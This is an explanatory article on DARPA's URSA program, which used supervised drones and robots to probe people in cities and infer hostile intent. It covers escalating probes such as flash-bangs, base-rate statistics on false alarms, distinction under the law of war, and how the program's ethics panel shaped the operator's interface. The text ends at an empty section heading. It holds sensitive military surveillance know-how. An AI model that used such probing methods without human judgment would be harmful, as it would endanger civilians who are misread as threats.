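# DARPA's URSA program and its built-in ethical, legal and societal review

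## What was URSA, and who built it?

Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk technology for the US Department of Defense. DARPA invited proposals in the spring of 2018. It wanted drones and ground robots, supervised by soldiers, to go into a city ahead of a foot patrol, warn the people they met and observe their responses, which would help the soldiers tell an attacker from a bystander. URSA also became known for its ethical review. A panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and academics began advising the program before DARPA awarded any contracts.

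### How DARPA runs a program

The Eisenhower administration set up DARPA in 1958 in response to Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite. The agency has no laboratories of its own. It hires program managers from universities, companies and the armed forces, usually for three to five years. Each manager picks a problem, argues within the agency for funding, and pays outside organizations to do the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) describes a flat organization that trusts these managers, gives them autonomy and room for risky ideas, and tolerates failure. Congress has helped by loosening the rules on hiring and contracting, which brings in companies that might otherwise avoid the Pentagon. DARPA's budget was about $3.5 billion in fiscal 2021, slightly less than in 1996 after adjusting for inflation.

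A DARPA program usually starts with a public call for proposals, known as a broad agency announcement. The program manager picks several bidders, whom DARPA calls performers, to work on the same problem in parallel. The work runs in phases, and at the end of a phase DARPA compares what the performers have built and drops some of them, a step known as a down-select. If the technology works, DARPA hopes that the Army, Navy, Air Force or Marine Corps will take it over and pay for the rest of its development. Many programs never get that far, and DARPA considers that acceptable.

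### The patrol problem

On its program page, *URSA*, DARPA describes the difficulty of finding an enemy in a city. Buildings hide fighters as they move and approach, and the civilians around them need protection. US forces therefore send foot patrols to look for threats, which takes many people and a lot of time and exposes the patrols to attack. DARPA wanted machines to detect and identify hostile forces before any American came into contact with them.

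Army Lt. Col. Philip Root, then acting deputy director of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, emphasized a different purpose in an April 2019 interview with FCW, then a trade publication on federal technology (*Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?*). Root accepted that URSA could be seen as a way of finding targets, but he disliked that view and preferred to think of it as a way for noncombatants to get clear. An advance warning would let people go indoors, and the soldiers would have a file of observations on anyone who later wandered into the patrol's path. Above all, Root wanted to keep soldiers and noncombatants from surprising each other. The protective aim and the targeting aim depend on the same sorting, because each time the machines help a bystander to leave, the people who remain become a smaller and more suspect group.

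DARPA ran related programs alongside URSA. Defense Media Network's *Fighting in Megacities* introduces a series of DARPA programs on urban combat with an imagined case in which hackers have brought down an American power grid from a high-rise in a Middle Eastern city of 12 million people. Most of the building's floors hold innocent people, including dozens of children. A cruise missile would be easy to send but would kill them all. Root also managed Squad X, a program to give infantry squads robots and AI as partners. DARPA (2019) tested it with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California. Root spoke there of a race with potential adversaries to put autonomy to military use.

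### Supervision, intent and the law

Under supervised autonomy, a machine moves and acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. It lies between remote control, where a person steers the machine, and full autonomy, where nobody oversees it. DARPA promised on its page that humans would make the final decision on whether to escalate or reduce the response to a perceived threat, as they do today. It is less clear how much the machines would do before that decision. Root told FCW that the autonomy would never do the probing on its own. But in May 2018 GCN, a magazine on government computing, described a worked example that DARPA had published with its call, in which drones confront a pedestrian several times before URSA alerts the human supervisor. The example doesn't make clear whether the supervisor was already watching and approving the drones' actions, and "supervised" could cover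 either arrangement.

The term "hostile intent" comes from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force. American troops may defend themselves against a hostile act, which is an attack under way, and against hostile intent, which is the threat of an imminent attack. Positive identification is a separate requirement that soldiers have reasonable certainty that a person or object is a lawful target before attacking.

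These rules rest on the duty of distinction, a foundation of the law of war. Those who fight must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and may direct attacks only against combatants and military objects. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions codifies this duty. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts distinction as customary law that binds every state.

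Showing hostile intent is different from belonging to an enemy force. An enemy soldier asleep in a barracks shows no hostile intent but is still a lawful target, and a patrol may shoot a shopkeeper who aims a rifle at it even though he belongs to no army. On an open battlefield, uniforms are enough to identify most enemy fighters. In a city where fighters dress like everyone else, soldiers have little besides conduct to go on, and URSA set out to measure conduct. DARPA mixes the two ideas on its program page. Within a few lines, it describes the program as meant to discriminate hostile intent, detect hostile forces, establish positive identification and tell hostile people from innocent ones. Yet ignoring a warning is evidence of what a person may be about to do, and much weaker evidence of whether that person belongs to an armed group.

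### A similar plan in the 2018 budget

In February 2018, about three months before GCN's report, DARPA published its budget request for fiscal 2019. The volume on tactical technology, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), has an entry for a program named Persistent Deterrence in Urban Environments. The program was a response to the large number of troops an army needs to keep the enemy from filtering back into a district it has cleared in a very large city. DARPA proposed to hold such areas for long periods with no soldiers physically present.

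The program was modeled on the police officer on the beat, whose visible presence deters crime. Autonomous aircraft and ground robots would watch an area openly, so that the enemy would know of them and stay away. According to the entry, police and soldiers follow rules that match force to the level of hostility and to their confidence that a person is up to something "nefarious". The program was to demonstrate machines that could escalate in the same way among both civilians and enemies. DARPA wanted new sensors, aircraft with "lethal and non-lethal capabilities", possibly ground vehicles, and software to predict the routes an enemy would take.

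For fiscal 2018, DARPA mostly planned studies of what commanders needed, what the sensor range and battery life should be, and where an adversary was likely to go. In fiscal 2019, it planned to begin building sensing, tracking, and lethal and non-lethal capabilities into aircraft. It budgeted $5 million for fiscal 2018 and $15 million for fiscal 2019.

Like URSA, Persistent Deterrence was to put robots openly among city residents and have them step up their response as suspicion grew. But URSA is not named in the budget entry or listed among the other programs in the same part of the budget, so the entry documents a similar plan from the same year but does not establish that URSA grew out of it. Persistent Deterrence was also meant to replace soldiers on the street, while URSA was meant to serve soldiers on their way there. DARPA planned to put weapons on the Persistent Deterrence aircraft,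 but its call for URSA proposals included no such plan, and DARPA said there that it was not looking for the development of new "effectors", the military term for devices that act on a target.

### Contracts and phases

DARPA wanted algorithms from URSA's bidders. According to GCN, it asked for new techniques to separate threats from noncombatants quickly, and told bidders to keep costs down by using existing hardware, software and simulators where they could. The software had to accumulate evidence over time and from several sources, fast enough to help soldiers on foot. It also had to follow a person through a city, and recognize the same person again, accurately enough for troops to act on the result. Bidders had to work out how much human intervention was appropriate, so the meaning of "supervised" was one of the research questions. DARPA planned two phases over 36 months and offered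 up to $22 million for the first, to be split among several winners.

Four organizations won Phase 1 contracts, in December 2018 and January 2019. Draper Laboratory is a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which grew out of the university laboratory that designed the Apollo guidance computer. SRI International is a nonprofit research institute in California. Scientific Systems Company, also in Massachusetts, and Soar Technology (SoarTech), in Michigan, are smaller firms that work on autonomy and AI for the military. FCW reported that the four contracts totaled $22.6 million. That was well under 1 percent of DARPA's budget for one year, and less than the $36.7 million that Squad X, another DARPA program, had in fiscal 2018.

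Phase 1 was to last 18 months. Root expected the performers to test whatever they had ready as they went, in simulation, in augmented reality (computer images laid over a real scene) and in the field, and to finish with social science experiments in which real people encountered robots. Each performer would then demonstrate its work, and DARPA would keep about two of them for Phase 2. "I'm not convinced that it's going to work," Root told FCW, but he said someone should be trying so that later work could use the lessons.

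Only the team led by SoarTech went on to Phase 2, according to the website of Kitware, a computer vision company that was one of its subcontractors. The other subcontractors were the Michigan Tech Research Institute and Threat Tec. Kitware says there were three teams in Phase 1, whereas FCW had named four companies. One of the four may have dropped out or joined with another, but neither Kitware nor FCW explains the difference. Kitware also doesn't say why DARPA kept one team instead of two.

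Kitware was responsible for the video analysis. Its software was to detect people, recognize them when they reappeared, and classify what they were doing, using video from fixed ground cameras, drones and ground robots. Some of the processing would run on board the drones and robots. The company also agreed to help analyze the program's legal, moral and ethical questions. Phase 2 would involve far more field testing than Phase 1, with trials in real-world settings from 2020 through the spring of 2022.

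These dates fit the original plan fairly well. Eighteen months after the first contracts was mid-2020, and the contract number Kitware cites for its URSA work is from fiscal 2020, which ended that September. Thirty-six months after the first contracts was around the end of 2021, so the last trials on Kitware's schedule were set for a few months later than planned. Kitware was writing before those trials, though, and its expectation of finishing testing by spring 2022 does not establish when the program closed.

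By then, people and attention had begun to shift away from URSA. A DARPA solicitation numbered for fiscal 2021 lists Root as deputy director of a different branch, the Defense Sciences Office. Martin (2020) reported in *DARPA to Seek Studies for Simplified Urban Operations* that in October 2020 the agency was preparing to fund studies on how to simplify military engagements in cities and get around the limits of current surveillance. The program, Non-Escalatory Engagement to Reduce Dimensionality, was small, with about $1 million for each project. Its subject was similar to URSA's, but Martin does not establish that one grew out of the other.

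The public accounts of URSA contain little about its results. DARPA's program page lists no dates, funding amounts, performers or findings. Kitware's page omits the contract value and test results, and its praise for the team's "successful performance" in Phase 1 is a contractor's description of its own work. Neither page records what Phase 2 cost, when URSA ended, or whether the Army or the Marine Corps took over any of the software.

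## Could URSA tell hostile people from innocent ones?

Without accuracy figures, outsiders cannot say how well URSA worked, but they can examine its reasoning. DARPA published a worked example in 2018, and Philip Root, who managed the program, explained the method to reporters a year later. The method makes statistical sense if innocent people who fail one test are no more likely than other innocent people to fail the next, but in a real city they often would be.

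### DARPA's scenario

The example, which GCN reprinted, begins near an American base overseas. A fixed sensor detects someone crossing an intersection toward the base, away from the normal pedestrian routes. A drone gives a warning over a loudspeaker, and the person runs into a neighboring building. Later the system detects someone leaving by a different door at the far end, confirms that it is the same person, and sends a second drone. The person is again heading for a restricted area. To get his attention, the drone sets off a flash-bang (a nonlethal device that makes a bright flash and a loud noise) at a safe distance, and it gives a sterner warning. A third drone flies directly in front of him and shines an eye-safe laser dot on him, but his gait and direction don't change. URSA then alerts the human supervisor and summarizes what it observed, what the drones did, how the man responded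 and where he is.

The warnings, the flash-bang and the laser dot are probes, actions a drone or robot takes to see how a person responds. A camera alone would have recorded only a man taking an odd route. Each probe is supposed to rule out an innocent explanation. Someone who had strayed toward the base by mistake would turn back at the first warning, and someone who hadn't noticed the warning would notice the flash-bang.

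Running into the building is poor evidence of hostility, however. Root told FCW that a drone might advise people to go to the nearest building, and a person who ran indoors after that message would be obeying it. The suspicion in DARPA's example therefore depends heavily on the man coming out of the second door, and on the software being right that he is the same man. If the match were wrong, the software would record a stranger who had never heard the first warning as having evaded it, and his first contact with URSA would be a flash-bang. Recognizing a person again from the air is hard. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 150 papers from the past decade on detecting, identifying and re-identifying people, describes difficulties in each task that cameras on the ground don't face.

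### The checkpoint as a model

DARPA wanted to "replicate a traffic control point, but do so in the wild," Root said in Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project*. In the example he gave FCW, a van approaches a checkpoint at 55 miles an hour, and the soldiers have 15 seconds from first seeing it to the moment it could explode. A van full of explosives looks the same from outside as a van full of children, so the soldiers put out a stop sign and watch what the driver does. If the driver ignores it, they may send up a flare or fire warning shots, depending on their rules of engagement. Root said that ignoring one sign, or even several, doesn't make the van a target, but that "at some point we say, 'You've failed a number of tests here.'"

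URSA was meant to run this sequence well ahead of the patrol, which would give the soldiers more than 15 seconds. Root told Defense One that the program would use autonomy "where suspicion is low" and give a human more control as suspicion rose. DARPA's example seems to conflict with that rule if the supervisor first gets involved at the alert, because the drones have already used a flash-bang on someone by then. The rule also lets the software's estimate of suspicion determine when a person steps in, so a human may never check an attacker whom the software rates too low.

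The sequence has gone badly wrong at a real checkpoint. The Sociable's *Pentagon wants autonomous surveillance vehicles that can distinguish friend from foe* recounts a June 2005 incident from the US military logs that WikiLeaks released. A vehicle carrying 11 civilians approached a checkpoint at Hurricane Point in Iraq. The driver failed every test, ignoring hand and arm signals and then warning shots, and kept accelerating. The guards shot at the grill to disable the vehicle and then at the driver, killing seven people, two of them children. The family had put its children on the floor, and the soldiers' report blamed the high death toll on the low shots at the grill. The incident closely resembles Root's example of a van full of children.

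### The arithmetic of rare threats

Two numbers describe how well a probe works. Sensitivity is the share of hostile people it flags, and specificity is the share of innocent people it leaves unflagged. A soldier needs to know how likely it is that a flagged person is hostile, which depends on both numbers and on the base rate, the share of all the people observed who are hostile.

Suppose, for illustration, that URSA watches 1,000 people, 2 of them hostile, and that each probe is 90 percent sensitive and 95 percent specific. Probing everyone once would flag, on average, 1.8 hostile people (90 percent of 2) and 49.9 innocent ones (5 percent of 998). A flagged person would therefore have about a 3.5 percent chance of being hostile (1.8 divided by 51.7).

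Repeating the probe helps a lot if the errors are independent, meaning that an innocent person who is flagged once is no more likely than any other innocent person to be flagged again. A hostile person is 18 times as likely as an innocent one to be flagged (90 percent against 5 percent), so each flag multiplies the odds of hostility by 18. The odds start at 1 to 499 and rise to 18 to 499 after one flag, 324 to 499 after two and 5,832 to 499 after three, which is a probability of 92 percent. But only 73 percent of hostile people would be flagged all three times, so some attackers would escape.

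Now suppose that 10 of the 998 innocent people can't hear or understand any of the probes, and fail every time.

| Flags in a row | Hostile people flagged | Innocent people flagged, if errors are independent | Chance a flagged person is hostile | Innocent people flagged, if 10 always fail | Chance a flagged person is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% | 59.4 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 39% | 12.5 | 11% |
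| 3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 92% | 10.1 | 13% |

If just 1 percent of the innocent people are in this position, the probability that someone flagged three times is hostile drops from 92 percent to 13 percent. A fourth probe lowers it slightly, to about 12 percent, because the ten innocent people fail again while some of the hostile people pass.

Root had seen part of this problem. He told FCW that people might stay outside because they were deaf or the street was noisy, and that the drone would then need another method, perhaps a laser on the ground to confirm that they had seen it. That is the right remedy statistically, because a second probe adds the most information when innocent people would fail it for different reasons than they failed the first. A laser would help with a deaf person, but much less with someone who doesn't speak the language of the warning, because a dot of light contains no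 instructions.

Hostile people's responses may not be independent either. A fighter who has learned how the drones work can obey every warning until they leave. The man in DARPA's example, who walks straight toward a base past three drones, is an unusually easy attacker to catch. In *The Pentagon Has a Plan to Use Robots to Patrol Cities*, published in The National Interest, Michael Peck thought such a system would be vulnerable to "false alarms and spoofing".

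### What DARPA planned to measure

Peck also reported that the Phase 1 goal was for the system to identify 12 of 20 enemy combatants on a patch of urban ground about the size of a football field, where there would also be 20 civilians. That is a sensitivity of 60 percent at a base rate of 50 percent, and a base rate that high makes flags much more likely to be correct. A system that met the goal with 95 percent specificity would flag 12 combatants and 1 civilian, so 92 percent of its flags would be correct. Among the 1,000 people in the illustration, about 2 percent of the same system's flags would be correct.

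A test with equal numbers can still measure sensitivity and specificity, because neither is defined in terms of the base rate. But 20 civilians are too few to measure a low rate of false alarms. Even if a team flagged none of them in a trial, its actual rate of false alarms could be as high as about 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Repeated trials with different people would narrow that range. Peck mentions no limit on how many civilians a team could wrongly flag.

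DARPA acknowledged the base-rate problem in October 2020, when it opened a small program called Non-Escalatory Engagement to Reduce Dimensionality (NEED). According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks NEED proposals*, the agency considered threats too rare, and the inference too complicated, for machines to detect them by passive observation alone. It still considered human judgment the most reliable method, though "replete with cognitive bias and imperfect memory". "Dimensionality" is the number of things an observer must consider, which is very large on a crowded street. A well-chosen interaction, or "engagement", would reduce them to one question that a person's response could help answer.

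In an example from Route Fifty (2020), a man sitting near an installation is either waiting for a bus or watching the base. A robot vehicle parks in his line of sight. If he moves to where he can see the base again, that is evidence of surveillance, and if he stays on the bench, he is probably waiting for the bus. DARPA asked each applicant for ten such engagements, aimed at threats such as ambushes, smuggling and the planting of explosives. Applicants had to specify the vehicle, the level of escalation, the responses they expected and how the vehicle's sensors would detect them. The parked robot has an advantage over a loudspeaker because the man needs no shared language to respond. But an innocent man might also move, since people waiting for a bus like to see down the street.

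NEED also departed from DARPA's 2018 URSA example, in which the drones first tried a spoken warning. The Sociable quotes DARPA as warning that "even minor interactions such as an audio hail are escalatory", because they change how local people behave and make false positives more likely. DARPA also pointed out that checkpoint guards respond to each failure to comply with a more aggressive step, which was the procedure Root had wanted to reproduce.

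DARPA planned to test the engagements on the URSA testbed, an environment for developing autonomous sensing systems that help commanders in cities. DARPA would measure the change in sensitivity and specificity compared with an unaided human who only watched. Route Fifty reports that DARPA would also compare the results with those of a human aided by passive machine detection, and that it chose not to set a fixed accuracy target.

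Scoring URSA against a human fits Root's defense of it. He told FCW that it would "absolutely not" be right but would be "better than the nothing we have now". Even a large improvement can leave most flags wrong. If a system cut the false-alarm rate among the 1,000 people from 20 percent to 10 percent, it would still flag about 100 innocent people to find 2 hostile ones. The comparison also leaves out that soldiers often walk over and question people. A good score might therefore show that questioning people works better than watching them, without showing that a robot should question them.

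No scores from either program appear to be public. DARPA's *Integrating ELSI* (2024), the page for a podcast episode that uses URSA as a case study, describes the program's aim but reports no findings. The nearest thing to a result comes from Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who later worked at DARPA. In Frazier, Crootof and Patja's *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (2024), also a podcast, she recalls a DARPA program in which only one performer met all the technical metrics and advanced to the next phase. That matches Kitware's account of URSA, but Crootof doesn't name the program or say what the metrics were.

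### How innocent people respond to robots

Root told FCW that URSA had behavioral psychologists and social science models, but that there was little data on how people respond to drones of this kind. He expected people to get angry, but said that angry suspects in interrogations are often innocent and upset at being caught up in it. He added that a person having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone. He warned that URSA might end up "terrorizing the population" and that "we could absolutely make the situation worse."

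His answer was that probes range from mild to harsh, and that the drones should probe only people who already seemed suspicious. He also thought the existing situation, in which soldiers and civilians surprise each other, was more dangerous. But the initial suspicion has to come from watching people before probing them, and DARPA's position in the NEED call was that machines couldn't do this reliably in a city.

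Later research on civilian robots supports Root's worry. *Human-Centric Aware UAV Trajectory Planning in Search and Rescue Missions* (2024) found that people were more likely to run away from a rescue drone the faster it approached. Whatever the drone's speed, they were less likely to run if it was shaped like a dog. So whether someone runs, as the man in DARPA's scenario did, depends partly on the machine's speed and shape.

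People also play with robots. In *Facial Features Integration in Last Mile Delivery Robots* (2024), researchers sent a delivery robot along a busy path at Johannes Kepler University in Austria at lunchtime, with an angry face, a happy face or none. They classed some of the pedestrians' behavior as "experimenting", which included blocking the robot's path, talking to it and filming it. A military robot could easily take the same behavior for obstruction or surveillance. Students at lunch are a poor stand-in for people in a war zone, who have more reason to be careful and frightened. Neither study included anyone with hostile intent, so they provide evidence about false alarms but not about how attackers would respond.

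### Can newer AI infer intent?

AI has improved a great deal since URSA's trials, but recent evidence doesn't settle the question. In August 2026, DARPA asked for software that would let small drones send back only the important parts of their video. Its call, *Semantically-Aware ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), covers scenes much like URSA's, such as a person loitering near a valuable site or a crowd dispersing unusually fast. DARPA judged object detectors and large vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to be weak when evidence is spread over time and space. It also called the large models fragile when data are scarce, as they typically are for rare threats.

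DARPA was asking for new technology, so it had a reason to stress what existing technology can't do. It was partly concerned with the limited power supply of a small drone. Better chips could ease that problem, but they wouldn't supply examples of real attackers responding to drones, which a developer would need to learn how an attacker's response differs from a bystander's.

High scores for predicting intent are hard to interpret without knowing what counts as hostile. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) reports 93 percent accuracy for aircraft. It defines an aircraft as hostile if it is attacking and belongs to one of the more threatening classes, such as fighters or military helicopters. URSA had the much harder job of detecting intent before an attack, among people who might all be dressed alike.

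### Doubt and the civilian presumption

Speaking to FCW about people who stayed on the street after a warning, Root said the military would give noncombatants every opportunity to leave and "anyone left would then have hostile intent." He soon qualified this, saying that someone who stayed outside "might have a really good reason" and that staying didn't mean they were hostile.

The qualification is correct. Suppose 900 of the 998 innocent people in the illustration go indoors and both hostile people stay out. The share of hostile people on the street rises from 0.2 percent to 2 percent. A patrol would have far fewer people to worry about, but 98 of the remaining 100 would be innocent.

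Root's first version also conflicts with the law. Daniels and Williams (2020), in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*, point out that international humanitarian law requires soldiers to treat people of unknown status as civilians. A person who stays silent after a warning is still of unknown status, and so must be treated as a civilian. Daniels and Williams both worked on URSA's ethical analysis, with DARPA funding, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon. They stress that URSA was not a weapons system, but conclude that a machine unsure of someone's status would have to check with a human operator before doing anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm. Designers would therefore have to build in enough time for the operator to review the machine's decision.

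Paul Scharre, a military technology expert at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advised URSA. He told Defense One that supervised autonomy didn't seem to raise many hard ethical problems, but that how a machine presents information to people matters quite a bit. He was comfortable with automation that presents facts but "less comfortable with the role of automation in judgments". He thought machines were not very good at judging whether someone is a combatant.

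On this view, URSA could report that a man kept walking after two warnings, and a soldier would decide what that meant. But the system relies on judgments made well before the final report. In DARPA's scenario, it first notices the man because he is outside "normal pedestrian pathways", so someone has already decided what is normal. Combining several responses into one score involves further judgment, and Root told FCW that URSA's engineers were inclined to build software that did this: "the performers just want a number."

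### The human who decides

DARPA's main safeguard, described in its *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy*, was that humans would make the final decision on whether to escalate. CNA, a nonprofit research organization, observed in 2018 that four years of international meetings on autonomous weapons had produced a widespread belief that human control, especially over the trigger pull, was the solution to the risks of autonomy.

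People tend to defer to what a machine tells them, and this automation bias weakens that safeguard. Crootof told Frazier and colleagues that many studies have found the bias, and mentioned drivers who followed their navigation systems into the ocean. It is most troubling when the stakes are high and things move fast, as is often the case in armed conflict. Daniels and Williams also warned that a system's outputs can bias its operators.

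URSA's supervisor would be in a particularly difficult position because the alert in DARPA's scenario lists the warnings a man ignored but doesn't include how many innocent people ignore the same warnings. The supervisor would need that number to judge the man's behavior. In the illustration with ten people who can't understand the probes, about seven out of eight people who fail three in a row are innocent, but a supervisor who saw three failures would probably guess that most of them are hostile.

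The best defense of URSA is that it could give people more time to decide. Soldiers at a checkpoint have 15 seconds to judge an approaching van. A supervisor alerted to someone several blocks away could look at the video, ask for another probe or send the patrol down a different street, provided false alarms didn't take up the extra minutes. The form of the alert matters too, and URSA's review panel asked for changes to the interface. In its 2026 call, DARPA requires drones to send each piece of evidence with its confidence, its uncertainty and the reason for sending it, so that the operator can check it.

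## How did the ethical and legal review work, and what did it change?

URSA's review panel met every three months and gave the program "written technical guidance", Root told FCW. Most of the changes that outsiders can trace to the panel concern the human supervisor's screen. The performers welcomed these changes as good engineering. That reflects well on the advice, but it makes it hard to tell how much influence the panel would have had if the performers had disagreed with it.

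### The panel's members

The panel first met before DARPA had any research teams under contract, so it had no technology to examine. Root told Defense One that the early meetings were for thinking about the ethical problems and "actually putting it on paper". He said he didn't know whether the technology would work, "but we know it will be far more ethical". He also wanted field trials, then planned for fiscal 2021, partly because they might reveal unforeseen ethical and legal problems.

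No full list of members appears to be public. Defense One names Paul Scharre as an adviser. He approved of the timing because experts who raise concerns early can influence how a technology develops. He was surprised that DARPA had picked URSA for this kind of review, because he saw few hard ethical questions in supervised autonomy.

Law professor Rebecca Crootof was very probably a member too. She told Frazier and colleagues that she had served on what she would now call an ELSI (ethical, legal and societal implications) working group for one DARPA program, which she didn't name.

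Daniels and Williams, analysts from the Institute for Defense Analyses, describe a research group of academics, philosophers, lawyers, military experts and analysts. Root describes the panel in similar terms, so the research group may have been the panel itself, or the institute may have done the panel's staff work.

### How the analysts worked

Daniels and Williams wanted to solve what they call a chicken-and-egg problem. Early in a project, analysts know roughly what could go wrong, but the design is too vague for them to fix anything specific. General principles don't help much, because an engineer can't easily turn a word like "equitability" into a specification. Their answer was to start the analysis early anyway and repeat it as the design became more detailed.

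Under this scheme, an assessor has to understand the system's purpose, its components and their limits, the relevant law, and how well a human does the same job. The assessor then compares what the system can really do with what it would do if everything worked. The developers help by walking through a whole mission on paper. They mark each point where control passes between person and machine, each point where the system makes a decision, and each part of the interface that might bias the operator.

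In DARPA's 2018 scenario, for example, they would mark the second door of the building, where the software has to recognize the man again.

Daniels and Williams also wanted developers to keep a separate written record of legal, moral and ethical concerns. It would list, without jargon, what the system depends on, where it could fail and what research is missing. They also asked for consistent vocabulary, because developers who use different names for the same component confuse the people assessing it. Their article mixes what the team did for URSA with general recommendations to the Pentagon, so it's unclear whether URSA's performers did all of this.

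Daniels and Williams mention two gaps that matter a great deal for URSA. There is a known lack of research on how reliably AI recognizes certain kinds of human behavior in images, which was a large part of what URSA's software had to do. Descriptions of the places where a system will operate also often rest on soldiers' recollections of combat, because few data sets capture the details of a particular place. Daniels and Williams thought officials who learned of such gaps early could fund the missing studies, but they don't say whether DARPA did so for URSA.

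### Was URSA the first?

Root told Defense One in March 2019, "It's the first time we've considered this program approach." He said earlier programs might consider ethics at the end, but his account was wrong for DARPA as a whole.

DARPA had been working on privacy and ethics in its research for most of a decade. Its Total Information Awareness program, a plan to search large databases for signs of terrorism, had led to a dispute over privacy, and Congress restricted its funding in 2003. By August 2010, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA sets privacy rules for its programs* (2010), the agency had adopted privacy principles meant to cover a program's whole life cycle. It had also asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for a broader study of ethics in military research. The result was the National Research Council's *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies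 and National Security* (2014).

The committee behind that study recommended that agencies screen every proposed project for ethical, legal and societal concerns, and look harder at the ones that raise any. It also recommended that agencies monitor projects after they begin, consult the public where needed, and review the whole procedure from time to time. It wanted the process to have a "light footprint" because it feared that a good policy would turn into a checklist.

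The same study describes two groups of outside advisers that DARPA already had. A panel of privacy experts met with the agency in February 2011, and DARPA intended the panel's members to help program managers with concerns that came up early in a program. In 2012 an advisory committee began work on Living Foundries, a synthetic biology program. According to the National Research Council, that committee helped shape DARPA's calls for proposals, reviewed every proposal, and monitored the research for new problems.

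On paper, the Living Foundries committee started earlier in the process than URSA's panel is known to have. Root said only that his panel began before the contracts, not whether it saw the call for proposals before DARPA published it or read any of the bids.

Neuroscience is another precedent. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2020, citing a presidential commission's 2014 report, that DARPA had required managers of neuroscience research to engage an independent ethics panel at the start of a project. DARPA officials also told the service in January 2018, a few months before the URSA call, that the agency already dealt with such concerns while formulating programs. This account is hard to reconcile with Root's claim, although it was DARPA's description of itself and some critics thought the agency did too little.

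Safe Genes, a DARPA program on controlling and reversing the effects of genome editing, is weaker evidence. Crootof writes in *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI* that the program brought various stakeholders together to draft a code of ethics for research on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. She doesn't say when that work began, and a group can write a code at any stage of a program. In the podcast episode notes *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024), DARPA presents Safe Genes and URSA together with In the Moment, a program on trust in human and machine decisions. DARPA writes that outside experts advised all three programs throughout, but it gives no dates for their work.

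Root may have used "we" to mean only the Tactical Technology Office, which URSA belonged to. Living Foundries, the neuroscience programs and Safe Genes were all in the life sciences, where ethical review was more familiar. URSA may well have been the first program in Root's office to convene a panel before choosing its engineers.

### What the performers changed

Crootof's few lines on the recommendations are the fullest public account of them. The working group recommended making URSA more explainable and transparent, with an interface that was more intuitive and less likely to bias the operator. The performers changed their designs in response. Crootof writes that the changes gave the operator more information and options, which made certain accidents less likely and let the system follow the operator's intent more closely.

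She doesn't describe the screens, but the performers' preference for a single number explains why this mattered. Suppose URSA gave a man a suspicion score of 80 out of 100 partly because he ran indoors after a drone spoke to him. A supervisor who sees only the score can only accept or ignore it. If the screen also shows that the drone had told people to go to the nearest building, the supervisor will realize that the man was following instructions. More options help too, because a supervisor who can only approve or reject an alert can't ask for another look.

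These changes fit Scharre's view that machines should present facts and leave judgments to people. They could also reduce automation bias, though a clearer screen can make people trust a bad system more. Only a test with real operators would show which effect was larger, and Crootof doesn't mention one.

The changes do less about false alarms. A better interface helps a supervisor dismiss a mistaken alert, but by then the drones may already have confronted an innocent person several times. The changes Crootof lists all concern what the operator sees and can do. None covers how the drones treat the person on the street, such as how close they may fly, what language they should use, or when they may set off a flash-bang, though her account is brief and the panel may have given advice on all of these.

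### The abandoned comparison

Crootof told Frazier and colleagues that DARPA had also tried to measure whether the advice was useful. The program had two tracks, only one of which was going to incorporate the working group's ideas, and the group's members didn't know this. That was sensible, since advisers who knew DARPA was scoring their advice might have favored suggestions that would raise the score.

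DARPA gave up the comparison because the performers wanted the advice. They told DARPA that each recommendation was simply good engineering, and they didn't want to build a version without it. Crootof said that the one performer that met all the technical targets and advanced was also the one that had adopted the most recommendations. The program stayed on schedule.

The program was almost certainly URSA. Crootof's article says URSA's designers welcomed the recommendations of its ELSI working group as "good engineering," the same phrase she used in the interview. The single winner also fits URSA. But this is an inference, since neither she nor DARPA has publicly made the connection.

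If the program was URSA, it had three or four teams, which is too few to establish much about whether the advice helped. If the advice made no difference, the team that took the most of it would still have had a one-in-three or one-in-four chance of being the one that advanced. So even if taking the most advice had guaranteed advancing, this outcome would be only three or four times as likely as it would be if the advice were worthless.

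The stronger team may also have taken more advice because it was stronger. A well-run team with engineers to spare can act on more suggestions than a struggling one, and it is more likely to hit its targets with or without advice. The abandoned track was supposed to distinguish between these explanations.

DARPA could still have run a smaller comparison without asking anyone to build a worse system. The known recommendations mostly concerned the interface, so one team could have made two versions of its alert screen, one with the recommended changes and one without. DARPA could then have randomly assigned each soldier to a version, had them all judge the same recorded scenes, and counted their mistakes. This would have tested the changes the ethicists asked for, though not whether ethicists improve a whole program.

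Crootof also has a stake in how the review is judged, since she helped give the advice and was working on ethics at DARPA by the time of the interview. She learned of the comparison and the performers' reactions only afterward. Her two accounts differ slightly. In the interview she said the performers described "every single recommendation" as good engineering, while in the article she said they welcomed "many" of them. The more modest version is easier to believe. Her point about the schedule is better supported, because the known dates of URSA's phases fit the original plan fairly well. The review evidently didn't delay the program much.

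Engineers can easily accept advice that improves performance, such as making a screen clearer. They have more reason to resist protections for civilians that make the system less useful. For example, the panel could have wanted drones to stay farther from people, which would have worsened the video, or to delete recordings of everyone they had cleared. If the performers really did see every recommendation as good engineering, the panel either never asked for such protections or asked for them in a form that took little away from the system. Scharre's surprise at the choice of URSA also suggests that the program was an easy test for an ethics panel, since it raised few ethical quandaries.

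### Could the panel have stopped or narrowed URSA?

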